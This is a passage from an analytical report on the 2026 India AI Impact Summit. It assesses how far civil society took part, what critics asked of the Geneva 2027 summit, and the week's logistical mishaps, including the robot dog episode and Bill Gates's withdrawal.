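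Free entry also does little for people who cannot afford the flight. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and rights groups, helped by bringing nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global South to New Delhi, according to the Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*.

### The count of 793 events

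The most widely used evidence about the programme comes from an essay by Gupta that appeared in Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, the day before the summit opened. The essay reports an analysis of 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations organised another 35%. If the two groups do not overlap, everybody else organised about 198 events.

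The analysis sorted events by organiser. The government group included the central IT ministry, the IndiaAI programme and the IT departments of states such as Goa, Odisha and Telangana. The industry group included large technology companies, start-ups and chambers of commerce, some of which also sponsored the summit. Gupta concluded that the government and large technology companies held the power to set the agenda.

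The essay does not explain how the analysis classified the many events with several hosts. For instance, the Indian non-profit IT for Change organised a discussion of public data systems on 18 February with the Australian government and two other organisations. A count could reasonably put such an event under government or civil society. Universities are also hard to classify. Gupta groups "aligned technical and academic institutions" with the government, but researchers at National Law University Delhi, a public university, are among the summit's critics.

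The total of 793 probably includes side events as well as the official programme. Sinha, also writing in Tech Policy Press, says that the analysis covered both. The organisers had planned just over 500 sessions and Ganesh mentions 300 side events, which together come close to 793. If civil society groups ran a larger share of the side events than of the main sessions, the combined percentages understate how far government and industry dominated the main programme.

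Knowing who organised a session is not enough to know who spoke at it. On 16 February Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, a persistent critic of large technology companies, spoke on a panel about women in AI hosted by two UN bodies, the networking site LinkedIn, a consultancy, a university and a group that promotes women in AI ethics. A civil society group can likewise fill its panel with company speakers. Someone would have to sort the 3,250 or so speakers by employer to find out which sectors they came from, and even that would not show what they said.

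The count also gives every event the same weight, whether it was a plenary with 20 heads of government or a panel in a side room. 198 would therefore be a very large number only if the events were prominent.

Gupta also describes a "rough keyword analysis" in which words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" saturated the agenda, while "accountability", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. The two findings may not cover the same material, because the first is about the whole agenda and the second is about a few prominent sessions. A session on "trusted AI" could also address discrimination without using the word in its title. The result is plausible, given that the Declaration has the same gaps, but it does not measure what people discussed.

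Gupta's better evidence is that the programme had a CEO Roundtable and a Leaders' Plenary but no event of similar standing for union leaders, human rights defenders or marginalised communities. Anyone could check this against the published schedule. It supports Gupta's argument that the format made multinational companies equal to governments, at least in status.

The count is cited more widely than its method justifies. Sinha attributes it to the Internet Freedom Foundation, Gupta's organisation, and Alanoca and Okolo cite Sinha's article and the Foundation's "mapping" as confirmation of what they saw in New Delhi. Three publications therefore rely on the same rough analysis. None of them describes how the Foundation itself was treated at the summit, so they are evidence about the schedule but not about how the organisers dealt with a critical Indian group.

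### What Sinha thought democratisation should mean

Sinha, who runs European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, used the count in a broader argument that France and India both treated their summits as trade events, meant mainly to attract private investment in domestic AI. By that standard, the New Delhi summit was already a big success by its third day, but Sinha thought it had wasted a chance to change the global debate.

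Sinha lists several inequalities that "democratising" AI would need to correct: between rich countries and the Global South, between the largest technology companies and smaller ones, between companies and consumers, and between the state and its citizens. India concentrated on giving domestic companies better access to data and infrastructure while keeping regulation light. Sinha calls this "a selective and narrow definition of democratization" that favours a few large foreign and Indian firms and a small part of local industry.

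Cheap AI chips, for example, reduce one of the inequalities by helping an Indian start-up compete with a larger foreign company, but they do not help a person whom a welfare department's software has wrongly removed from a list.

The summit's results mostly support Sinha's argument. The Declaration and the shared platforms are largely about access, and neither gives citizens any new protection against companies or governments. The phrase "a narrow sliver of local industry" is too harsh, though, because students and public bodies can also use the government's subsidised chips, and better language tests could help people outside the technology industry.

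Sinha also wanted India to bring together middle powers, countries with some influence of their own that depend on American and Chinese technology. They could have pooled resources and used their shared markets to bargain. Sinha's model was the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate on the basis of evidence and are supposed to build on their commitments at each meeting. The comparison is instructive but a little optimistic, since the AI summits lack the treaty and permanent secretariat that support climate negotiations.

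### Events that civil society groups ran

Civil society was more present than the harshest criticism implies. Computing reported that the organisers began planning in August 2025 and invited applications to run sessions before and during the summit. Its reporter found the selected content representative. Officials also formally recognised preparatory events that civil society organised. These included a workshop in Cape Town and a full-day event in New Delhi on making AI safety practical in the Global South, according to Global Network Initiative's account from before the summit.

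On 17 February, the Centre for Communication Governance and the Global Network Initiative held one of the largest official satellite events, with more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Reinforcements & Learning* names India, Brazil, Denmark, France and Germany among the governments that sent representatives. Officials from several countries that endorsed the Declaration therefore heard civil society's arguments, but too late to change the Declaration's wording.

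IT for Change took part in consultations for three of the seven working groups, those on human capital, resilience and democratising AI resources. On 18 February, it and its partners gathered more than 40 organisations and researchers, mostly from the Global South, to discuss minimum conditions for AI to be compatible with human rights and social justice. Its staff also spoke at or took part in at least six events that others organised. This is substantial participation for one non-profit, and it would not have been possible at the Bletchley Park summit.

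Many of these events happened away from the main venue. The roundtable on minimum conditions was at the India International Centre, elsewhere in the city. Ganesh attended a symposium on participatory AI, which studies how people affected by AI can help shape it, and hoped it would not always be "a fringe event". Ganesh thought many people at the main venue would have been interested in the research, but also saw some value in politely ignoring the hype.

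Alanoca and Okolo observe that such outside events have become more formal as the official summits have narrowed their focus. This gives people who work on AI ethics and safety a place to meet and speak freely, but they may spend the week talking mostly to each other. Several delegates told Devex (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, 2026) that some of the best conversations had moved to private dinners in hotels, which left fewer chances for technology, development and civil society people to mix. Priya Vora, who heads the Digital Impact Alliance, said the excitement had "kind of reinforced some of those silos".

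Sessions inside the venue could also be hard to notice. According to Alanoca and Okolo, Nelson made her criticisms of the summit's dates and the leaders' day on its only all-women panel. Karen Hao, who wrote a critical book on OpenAI, was also on the panel. The organisers had put it in the last slot of the last day, in a distant room. A survey of the programme would count this panel and the CEO Roundtable as one event each.

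The groups that took part were also mostly professional organisations. In the interview *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, Kalia asked Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, also of IT for Change, about the absence of unions and grassroots organisations. They said that experts had dominated the working groups and that the people whose lives AI already disrupts remained peripheral. Adding civil society sessions would not solve the absence of unions and grassroots groups if policy researchers filled them. A delivery riders' union, for instance, could describe what happens when an app cuts its members' pay or blocks their accounts, which a think tank knows only second-hand.

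### Influence on the outcome

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* is the most careful criticism of civil society's role. Its four writers had better access than most. Two work at the Global Network Initiative and two at the Centre for Communication Governance, so they helped to run the event for 400 people. They have an interest in a bigger role for organisations like theirs, but they did not ignore the opportunities India offered.

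Hickok and colleagues accept that India created space for civil society, but object that "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted." An organiser who grants space decides which sessions to approve, where to hold them and on which days their speakers may enter the building. Negotiation would have given civil society rights agreed before the summit, such as seats on the working groups, time to comment on drafts and replies to those comments. Because the groups had no agreed right to attend, they had no grounds for objecting to the closure on 19 February.

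Critics mainly conclude that wider participation did little to connect civil society's discussions with decisions about the agenda and the outcome. They do not give an example of a proposal that officials received and turned down. Their case is still strong, because the Declaration was nearly final before the summit opened and leaves out human rights, although rights groups had campaigned for a rights-based approach.

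Civil society organisations may have had influence earlier, through the working groups. IT for Change's three consultations show that the chairs listened to at least one critical organisation. But being consulted did not make an organisation a member. The working group on safe and trusted AI, for example, had only governments and international organisations as members. Nobody has published a record of what the consultations changed. The Declaration's focus on access to AI resources matches what many Global South organisations wanted, but the Indian government wanted it too, so the match doesn't prove that those organisations influenced the text.

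Civil society may have had more effect over a longer period. Hickok and colleagues think that wider engagement across the four summits helped bring equity, sovereignty and inclusion into the debate on AI governance. This is plausible, and would mean that outsiders can influence what governments discuss before they influence what governments agree to do. Claims about companies' influence deserve the same scepticism, because a chief executive's photograph with the prime minister is evidence of access but not of any effect on the Declaration.

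Civil society's involvement in the New Delhi summit was not clearly worse than at earlier summits. The table combines findings from Hickok and colleagues, attendance figures from Alanoca and Okolo, and an account of the Bletchley Park summit in Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*.

| Summit | Entry | Civil society's place | Link to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | By invitation, about 100 people | A few groups sat in round tables with ministers and heads of AI companies | Limited |
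| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 people, with restricted access to the main summit | Seats on a steering committee and in working groups | Varied between groups |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Open to the public except on 19 February | Many official sessions and satellite events, none of them on the level of the leaders' meetings | Weak |

Thousands of people could attend the New Delhi summit, but hardly any civil society groups spoke directly to ministers and company heads, as the very few organisations admitted to Bletchley Park had done. According to the Deccan Herald article, Bletchley is the closest the summits have come to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. However, the British government chose the critics, and some of them complained afterwards about the prominence it had given to a narrow part of the AI industry.

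The Paris arrangement was closest to what campaigners now want because it gave civil society formal seats before the summit. But its impact varied, and organisers restricted access to the main meeting. Formal seats do not guarantee influence, since a committee that advises on panel topics may have no contact with the diplomats who write the final statement.

Some obstacles to civil society participation come from how the summit series is organised. It has no secretariat, no agreed way to choose hosts and no system for checking whether earlier promises were kept. Hickok and colleagues point out that Switzerland's role as the next host was confirmed only in New Delhi. A government can assign a team to a summit at short notice, but a small organisation in Nairobi or Lima may need a year to raise money for travel. Each new host also designs its own procedure for outside contributions, so groups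 have to start again every time.

Data Privacy Brasil lists similar barriers at the AI summits and in recent UN negotiations: little access to preparatory documents, unclear decision-making and short deadlines for comments. It repeats a civil society leader's remark, made at a side event in New Delhi, that a place in the living-room photo is worth little if the important decisions happen in the kitchen. Devex reported that Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance called the lack of civil society engagement a "democratic deficiency". But she also thought that holding the summit in the Global South could stop a handful of countries from setting the rules alone.

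### Inclusion abroad and rights at home

Other critics thought India's treatment of its own citizens undermined its claims about inclusion. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group, wrote shortly before the summit that the official theme of democratising AI "risks obscuring deeply troubling domestic realities". It said that religious minorities and other marginalised communities faced growing surveillance, targeted hate and discrimination, and that unregulated use of AI was making this worse. It had also produced a report on the subject with the Internet Freedom Foundation.

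Amnesty's investigations in Telangana and Hyderabad support part of this charge because they concern specific government systems. The broader claim about democratic decline covers far more than AI, and nobody could settle it by studying a summit. However, the Declaration did not address the problem.

Gupta argues that Indian law and policy make it harder for people outside government to find out how public systems work. The government's AI policy documents leave out sensitive public uses such as policing and welfare, where a mistake can put an innocent person in jail before trial or deny a family its food ration. India's data protection law lets the government exempt public bodies, weakens the right to information and has no exception for journalism.

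Gupta cites India's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, as a precedent. In 2023 the G20 adopted an Indian-backed framework for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, that included commitments on human rights and transparency. India enacted its data protection law in the same period, but Gupta says it did so with little regard for those commitments. The precedent supports scepticism about summit texts, but it also weakens the critics' demand that the New Delhi Declaration mention human rights. If a government can endorse such commitments and then ignore them, the mention would have changed little without some way of holding governments to it.

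Gurumurthy and Chami told Kalia they would prefer a general law that applies constitutional rights to AI, including positive measures for vulnerable groups, along with sector-specific rules and enforcement bodies. They consider caste and gender discrimination a structural problem that developers cannot fix by correcting a biased product once. They also want continuous checks, because an AI system that passes an approval test may start to cause harm only when people use it. For example, a lending system could pass a regulator's pre-launch test and later reject more applicants from one caste because it has learned to use postcodes as a proxy for caste.

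Gupta linked the relatively sparse presence of Indian civil society at the summit to India's shrinking space for human rights work. Data Privacy Brasil reported that some organisations involved in recent global processes feared that signing an open letter or complaining about procedure could harm their visa applications. It did not name the organisations or say how many, and the fear was not confined to India. Such reports are hard to check because people who keep quiet leave little evidence. Hosts could easily promise in writing that public criticism will not count against a visa application.

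Gupta's criticism of the Sanskrit names for the summit's themes is less persuasive. Gupta associates them with Hindu cultural majoritarianism, which is a reasonable concern about Indian politics, but the names had no visible effect on what the working groups did.

The summit's defenders can point out that few possible hosts have a faultless record, and that excluding the rest would probably send the summits back to a few rich countries. Gurumurthy and Chami, severe critics of Indian AI policy, still thought the summit had opened some space for a vision of AI led by the Global South. They recommended that civil society use that space tactically and also press its demands elsewhere, because they consider large spectacles poor places for serious public debate.

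### What critics want from Geneva

The critics' proposals are mostly practical, and many would cost little. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance published the fullest list at the end of February. They want regular open consultations on a published timetable, some at events where Global South organisations already meet, such as the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa. Outsiders would help shape the agenda and draft the outcome document through working groups, a steering committee or expert panels. The hosts would publish written submissions and explain how these influenced decisions. They would also help participants with visas and travel, and review earlier commitments before announcing new ones.

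Data Privacy Brasil wants the record to include dissenting views and rejected proposals, as the internet governance meeting NetMundial+10 recommended in 2024. If a union asked for a session on the pay of workers who label data for AI and the organisers refused, they would have to publish the request and their reason. The union might still not get a session, but it could challenge the reason, and outsiders could see whether the organisers turned down unions more often than companies. Of all the proposals, this one would do the most to settle arguments about influence, because no such record exists for New Delhi.

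Alanoca and Okolo ask for dates that suit people from different regions, a role for civil society in designing the agenda, and financial help with attending in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. They warn that the choice of Geneva does not guarantee a better summit. Nearly half the speakers at the UN's 2025 AI for Good event in Geneva came from technology companies, and they say the researcher Abeba Birhane faced censorship over critical material. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and civil society discuss the same questions in the same room.

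Swiss officials heard many of these demands directly on 6 May, when the Swiss Federal Office of Communications co-hosted an online workshop with the two organisations behind the February list. More than 65 people from five regions attended, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Human rights came up first in every regional group, and the most consistent practical request was money for travel. African participants wanted protection against data being extracted without communities' consent. Latin American participants asked that companies be expected to investigate and address the human rights effects of their products, and the Asian group asked whether the promises made in New Delhi would be tracked in Geneva.

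The workshop also discussed a public register that would list an owner and a deadline for each commitment, along with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The companies' promise of usage statistics would be an easy first entry. Much of the Declaration could not be entered because it gives nobody a task, so a register would also put pressure on governments to write clearer promises.

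The Swiss response has been friendly and, so far, general:

| Demand | Swiss response |
|---|---|
| A role in setting the agenda | Consultations before the summit that are open to civil society |
| Help for Global South participants | A stated priority, with no travel fund in the August announcements |
| Follow-up on earlier commitments | A wish to give the series continuity, with no public register so far |
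| Limits on corporate influence | A promise that sponsors' money will not affect the agenda or political outcomes |
| Better dates | 21 and 22 June 2027, well clear of Lunar New Year and Ramadan |

At the May workshop, officials said they wanted to hear from people and companies in the Global South and to learn from other digital governance processes. In July Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition when he called for genuinely multistakeholder processes, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. He added that developing countries' participation in AI would be one of Switzerland's themes in 2027. In August the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced the open consultations as part of the "Road to Geneva" event series.

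Switzerland's first consultation only partly met the critics' demands. Two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate the April round table, and anyone could respond in writing, but attendance at the round table was by invitation. Digital Watch reported that organisers received 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) summarises the results for the Swiss government. It describes patterns in the contributions and is not presented as a representative survey, but it is a useful public record of the proposals. The next step would be for the government to publish which proposals it accepted and why.

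The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) contains the promise about sponsors and puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. If an average trip cost 4,000 francs, paying for 200 people to attend would cost 800,000 francs, or about 13% of that budget. This is a significant sum but not an impossible one, and sponsors or foundations could pay part of it.

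Outside organisations can influence a summit without sponsoring it. digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* says that the association, whose members include many companies, can directly help shape the summit as an official partner. This does not break the promise about sponsors' money, but civil society groups could reasonably ask for the same status and for a published list of partners and what each may do.

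The participatory AI symposium that Ganesh described will next take place alongside the Geneva summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's events page, so its researchers will again be near the leaders' meeting. Switzerland announced in August that civil society would participate in the summit, but left open whether civil society representatives can attend the sessions with heads of government and company executives.

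## Crowding, traffic and the withdrawal of Bill Gates

Exhibitors and speakers, like civil society groups, missed meetings they had come for. During the week of the summit, exhibitors stood outside the halls that held their stalls, and speakers were stuck in traffic when their sessions began. Mukesh Ambani was late for his speech announcing Reliance's $110 billion investment because security took so long. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, withdrew from a keynote a few hours before it was due. These events had different causes, and the organisers were responsible for only some of them, though press reports often list them as one run of mishaps.

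### Homeless people and the approach road

Mathura Road leads to the summit's venue, Bharat Mandapam. Gupta, who takes the road to court every other day, wrote on 15 February about last-minute repairs during the previous week and the forceful eviction of homeless people who lived beside it. Gupta described boys painting the railings with their bare hands in the morning rush hour. The Wire (2026) also reported that officials had "cleared" homeless people from streets and public spaces during a citywide beautification drive, and that similar removals had preceded other international events in Delhi.

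Neither account gives the number of people or where they went, so the scale is unknown. A later document makes the reports easier to believe. On 4 May the Municipal Corporation of Delhi asked the police, the shelter board and the public works department to move homeless people from footpaths, central verges and the spaces under flyovers into shelters, according to The Pioneer's *MCD asks agencies to shift homeless to shelters ahead of global summits* (2026). It did so because two international summits were planned for Bharat Mandapam at the end of that month. Clearing the streets seems to be a routine part of preparing for events there.

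The May letter also suggests that officials would defend the practice as an offer of shelter. That defence depends on whether the shelters had free beds and whether people went willingly, and the February reports contain no information on either point. The city authorities probably gave the orders, not the IT ministry, but the occasion was the summit, whose slogan was "welfare for all, happiness for all". If the reports are accurate, this was the most serious harm connected with the preparations, worse than visitors losing an afternoon to a missed panel, because people forced off a pavement can lose bedding, identity papers and a place near work.

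### Opening day

On Monday 16 February, visitors found long queues, poor signs and too few seats, and some sessions could not fit everyone who wanted to attend. The Express Tribune's *India's AI Summit opening in New Delhi marred by long queues, confusion* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that journalists spent much of the day trying to find out whether they needed a digital QR code or a physical pass. Some physical passes were not ready. Several people due to speak on Tuesday were still waiting for organisers to confirm their sessions.

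The worst disruption came from Prime Minister Modi's visit to the exhibition. Dhananjay Yadav, founder of the Indian AI wearables company NeoSapien, described it in a post quoted by The Wire. Security staff arrived at noon to clear the area for a visit due at 2 pm. One officer told colleagues to let Yadav stay, but another group then ordered him to leave at once. When he asked whether to take his devices, they said that other exhibitors were leaving even their laptops and that security would look after everything. The gates stayed closed until about 6 pm, and when a volunteer went back for the devices, they were gone.

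Yadav later said the police had found them by checking CCTV footage, according to *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) in Fortune. Other exhibitors also complained of thefts, and the organisers said they had recovered and returned the missing items. The theft therefore did less lasting damage than the first headlines implied, and Yadav's account is more useful as evidence of how the clearance worked. Two security teams gave opposite orders, nobody offered exhibitors a safe place for their equipment, and a visit scheduled for the early afternoon closed the halls for six hours.

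Other attendees gave accounts consistent with this exhibitor's. Maitreya Wagh, co-founder of the voice AI start-up Bolna, wrote from outside the gates that the company could not reach its booth and might set up a small one in a nearby café. Delegates told Reuters that unclear instructions had left many people scrambling to retrieve their belongings. Romil Rungta, head of sales at another exhibitor, YuVerse, complained of having no food or water after the clearance. The opposition Congress party circulated his complaint and accused Modi of "gatecrashing" the summit for a photograph.

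The Wire reported that the venue had no Wi-Fi, so digital payments failed and people without cash could not buy food or drink. Shaastra, however, described visitors buying biryani and dumplings through India's phone payment system and treated the slow internet as a minor problem. Its retrospective covered all six days and said the event had become somewhat more orderly by the second, so the network may have improved after Monday.

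The entry rules are harder to excuse. Nolan reports that the venue banned keys, laptops, cosmetics and earbuds, and that guards enforced the ban more strictly at some times than at others. The ban was odd for an exhibition of computer technology, and several journalists had to argue to bring in the laptops they needed for work. A ban enforced unevenly does little for security, because someone with a dangerous item can try another gate or another day, and it still delays honest visitors.

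### The apology and the closed roads

Vaishnaw apologised on Tuesday, in what Voice&Data described as the government's first formal response. "If anybody has faced any problems yesterday, my apologies for that," the minister said. He said staff were working day and night and a "war room" had been dealing with problems since Monday, and he asked visitors for feedback. He pointed to the summit's popularity rather than explaining the problems in detail, calling the response "phenomenal" and the event the biggest AI summit in the world. Outlook India's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Apologises for AI Summit Troubles* reported that the crowd was much larger than expected.

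He also said, prematurely, that the organisation was now "very smooth". On Wednesday, footage on social media showed scores of people walking for miles through central Delhi. Police had shut the roads, there were no taxis, and nobody had arranged shuttle buses, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates pulls out of India AI summit* (2026). Deccan Herald's *Roads blocked, cabs barred, metro closed* (2026) adds that cars could not enter the area outside Bharat Mandapam, nor could passengers enter the nearest metro station.

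The police closed roads to let important people's convoys pass, which people in Delhi call "VIP movements". Nolan points out that this may work with one or two such visitors, but the summit brought dozens of political leaders and chief executives. Hypothetically, if 20 leaders each made four trips a day and each trip closed a road for 15 minutes, the closures would total 20 hours a day across different roads.

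Several well-known participants were caught in the traffic:

- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, waited at a roadblock for 45 minutes and could not reach an event about the report at the Canadian embassy. He gave his talk over a blurry video link.
- Sara Hooker, the head of an AI company, spent four hours in traffic after going to change for a dinner with the prime minister, and missed it.
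- Guests at the Imperial Hotel had to squeeze into a corridor to make way for a VIP. A second guard ran up and insisted that two of them were VIPs too, but nobody moved for at least ten minutes.

Bengio's absence was the most relevant to the summit's content. His report is one of the few scientific assessments of AI risk prepared for many governments, and neither the Declaration nor the company commitments dealt with the severe risks of frontier AI. But the audience at the embassy heard him, and the texts were nearly finished by then, so the event lost some discussion because of the roadblock, but probably nothing else.

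On Thursday 19 February, the leaders' day, the traffic police announced restrictions from 7.30 to 10 am and from 5 to 9 pm. The Pioneer's *Commuters stuck for hours amid AI summit restrictions* reported that the effects lasted all day and reached many of the main roads in the government district. Most of the delayed drivers had nothing to do with AI and did not benefit from the summit's open access. A small, closed meeting of the same leaders would have delayed them almost as much.

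The exhibition was closed to the public on Thursday. Reuters' *Bill Gates pulls out of India AI summit amid Epstein scrutiny* (2026) calls the closure a surprise move that angered companies with stalls and left the compound largely deserted after three days of crowds. A company that had planned for five days at the summit lost all of Thursday and about six hours of Monday. The extra Saturday and later closing times made up for much of this, but not for exhibitors who had already booked travel home.

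Jay Gala, a researcher at Microsoft, complained on social media that the researchers and founders the summit was meant for "get treated like we don't matter" and wait for hours while an official passes. Pawan Khera, a spokesman for the opposition Congress party, likewise asked how India could expect engineers to walk such distances and then complain that entrepreneurs were leaving the country. Congress had a political interest in the government's embarrassment, but Gala and the exhibitors had come to take part, and their complaints don't depend on the party's use of them.

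### How far open access explains the disorder

Defenders attribute the disorder to India's decision to let in anyone who registered. With more than 250,000 registrations, some queues were inevitable, and Shaastra compared the opening to the usual confusion of a big Indian wedding. A student who waited two hours in New Delhi would not have been admitted to the earlier summit at Bletchley Park. Participants told NBC News that far more people could attend than at earlier summits, though fewer of the senior officials and executives who make policy were there (Jett and Perlo, 2026, *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*).

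This is a fair answer to complaints about queues and full rooms, but many of the week's problems had little to do with the number of visitors.

| Problem | Did the size of the crowd cause it? | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Queues and full rooms | Mostly | A daily limit on entries, or tickets for a fixed time |
| Poor internet and phone service | Partly, since reception at the venue is apparently unreliable even on quiet days | Extra network equipment, tested before the opening |
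| Halls closed for six hours on Monday | No, the prime minister's visit did | A visit before opening time, with notice to exhibitors |
| Visitors stranded after sessions | Partly, but road closures were the main cause | Shuttle buses and an open metro station |
| Speakers without confirmed sessions | No | A final programme several days earlier |
| Confusion over passes and banned items | No | One published set of rules for every gate |

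These remedies are all ordinary. The shuttle buses alone would have helped thousands of people, and the government could have reserved a lane for them, since it was able to close the capital's main roads.

The organisers were partly responsible for the size of the crowd because they had set no limit on registrations. They could track the total, yet they kept registration open as it passed what the venue could handle. Krishnan's excuse that they never expected such demand explains only why the early plans were too small. They could have asked people to choose a day, as many museums do, without excluding anyone from the summit.

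A more basic cause was the decision to hold an open fair and a meeting of heads of government in the same place and the same week. A fair works best when people can come and go freely, but protecting leaders requires sealed buildings, searched halls and empty roads. Whenever the two conflicted at Bharat Mandapam, security took priority and the public waited outside. Moving the leaders' meetings to another building would not have eased the city's traffic, but it could have kept the exhibition open on Thursday.

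These failures affected who could take part, so they undermine the summit's claim to openness as well as its organisers' reputation for competence. Registration was free, but poor planning created other barriers, which were hardest on people with little time or money. One woman told Nolan that she had travelled for three hours through the traffic and then queued for another two. A visitor from a distant state with only one free day could not try again the next day, as a Delhi resident could. Staying longer was expensive, and Gupta reported that some hotel rooms reached $6,000 a night. Many visitors also complained of a "VIP culture" that made them feel like third-class citizens.

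The disorder seems to have kept few foreign leaders and executives away. Bloomberg's *Modi’s Chaotic AI Summit Showed India’s Clout and Constraints* (2026) says that logistics "remained an ordeal all week". A longer version published in The News, *Modi’s chaotic AI summit showed India’s clout and constraints* (2026), still treats the gathering as a forceful display of Indian influence. Reema Bhattacharya, an analyst at the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft, said that the government had wanted India to be seen as the leader of the Global South and had "achieved what they wanted to achieve". She may well be right about the country's image among governments and large companies, but that does not address the complaint of a founder locked out of a booth.

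### The robot dog

The most widely mocked episode of the week began on Tuesday, when a professor of communications at Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi, told the state broadcaster DD News that the university's Centre of Excellence had developed a robot dog called Orion. Internet users quickly recognised it as the Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree sells from $1,600. *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* (Roy, 2026) reports that the university first complained of a "propaganda campaign". On Wednesday, officials ordered it to take down its stand, and it apologised, saying that its representative had been "ill-informed" and had no permission to speak to the media. The professor denied having explicitly claimed that the university had created the dog.

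The university was mainly to blame. With more than 600 start-ups on the list of exhibitors, the organisers could hardly trace the origin of every machine, and they acted within about a day. But the government had helped spread the false claim, because Vaishnaw had shared the clip from his official account before deleting it, according to Moneylife's *AI Expo*. The minister's request that people also look at the many good exhibits was reasonable, because one university's dishonesty or carelessness has no bearing on the quality of other exhibitors' work.

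Shaastra mentions an investigation which found that the Galgotias stand was larger than the combined space in the same hall for a research institute and four Indian Institutes of Technology, which are among the country's best engineering schools. Galgotias may have asked or paid for more room, but this detail reflects more directly on the organisers, because they decided how to divide the hall and visitors take a large stand as a sign that its occupant is important.

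### The withdrawals of Jensen Huang and Bill Gates

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, cancelled on Saturday 14 February, two days before the summit opened. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels Visit to India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes the company as citing "unforeseen circumstances". Nvidia's managing director for South Asia, Vishal Dhupar, later said that Huang was ill. The company sent a delegation under Jay Puri, an executive vice-president. Huang's absence was a disappointment because the organisers had used his name to promote the event, but the queues were not the reason for it, since he cancelled before they formed.

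Gates withdrew much later and more awkwardly:

- In January the US Department of Justice released emails between staff of the Gates Foundation, his philanthropic organisation, and Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender.
- On 5 February the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told staff that any association of Epstein with their work left him feeling "somewhat sullied". Angelo (2026), in *As Gates’ Epstein connection unnerves staff, his foundation looks for a way*, cites the Financial Times for the remark.
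- By midday on 17 February Gates's name had disappeared from the summit's website. Rahul M (2026), in *'Bill Gates Will Deliver Keynote At India AI Impact Summit As Scheduled'*, reported that the organisers had given no explanation. The foundation responded to the speculation by confirming that he would attend and give his keynote. He was already in India, and KQ2, an American television station, reported that he met the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh that day.
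- On 19 February, hours before the speech, the foundation said that he would not give it. Ankur Vora, who runs its offices in Africa and India, spoke instead.

The foundation said the decision was meant "to ensure the focus remains on the AI Summit's key priorities". It did not mention Epstein, and its representative did not reply when Reuters asked whether the withdrawal was connected with the released files. PTI's *Bill Gates to skip India AI Impact Summit keynote amid Epstein file* (2026) reported that the foundation had given no reasons. That is slightly too strong, but the foundation did not say what would have taken attention away from the summit.

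Journalists linked the withdrawal to Epstein. PTI, an Indian news agency, reported that the organisers had expressed discomfort about having Gates speak after his name appeared in the documents. If so, the decision was not the foundation's alone, and the absence of his name from the website may have been an early sign of it. The emails suggest that Gates and Epstein met several times after Epstein had served a prison sentence, and that they discussed philanthropy. Gates has said that the relationship went no further and that meeting Epstein was a mistake. The timing makes it likely that the controversy led to the withdrawal, but this is an inference from press reports, not the foundation's own account.

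The controversy has little bearing on the quality of the summit, because it concerned a speaker's past conduct and could have happened at a perfectly run conference. The organisers can fairly be criticised only for how they handled it. They let Gates's name disappear without explanation and left people guessing for two days. If they did not want him to speak, telling him before the summit opened would have attracted less attention than a cancellation on the day when most of the world's press was watching. The audience lost a famous speaker but still heard from the Gates Foundation.

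News agencies nevertheless grouped the withdrawal with the logistical problems. Associated Press (2026) listed the long lines, the robot dog and Gates's cancellation among the summit's troubles. Each item was accurate, but a reader could easily take all three as signs of bad management. The long lines were such a sign, but a university was mostly to blame for the robot dog, and Gates's absence mostly had to do with Gates himself.

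### The photograph and Amodei's remark

The summit's best-known picture was also taken on Thursday. Modi brought Sundar Pichai of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and 11 others on stage to mark the launch of the company commitments, and they raised their joined hands above their heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic stood next to each other but did not hold hands, though each held hands with the person on his other side. The picture spread quickly on Indian social media. Altman later said he was confused and did not know what to do.

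Amodei gave his version in a June interview with Bloomberg, quoted in *'India's AI Summit Was Extremely Disorganised'* (Kanchwala, 2026). "The summit was extremely disorganised," he said. He said the executives had come up at the last minute, somebody had changed the order they stood in, and after a first picture Modi had suddenly told everyone to hold hands. He added that he was not criticising India in particular, because all international summits with heads of state were "super disorganised".

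Congress leaders used the remark to criticize the summit. Amitabh Dubey, a party official, posted a clip of the interview, and Abhishek Singhvi joked that the summit had been about "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya, who heads the IT department of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), replied that Congress was circulating an edited clip to malign a "hugely successful" event. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India’s AI Summit ‘disorganized’* (Sunil, 2026), the BJP complained that the clip left out Amodei's comment about other summits.

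The BJP had a point about the omission, since Amodei's full answer does not single India out. But he still called the New Delhi summit extremely disorganised, and his view that other hosts are just as bad does not withdraw that criticism.

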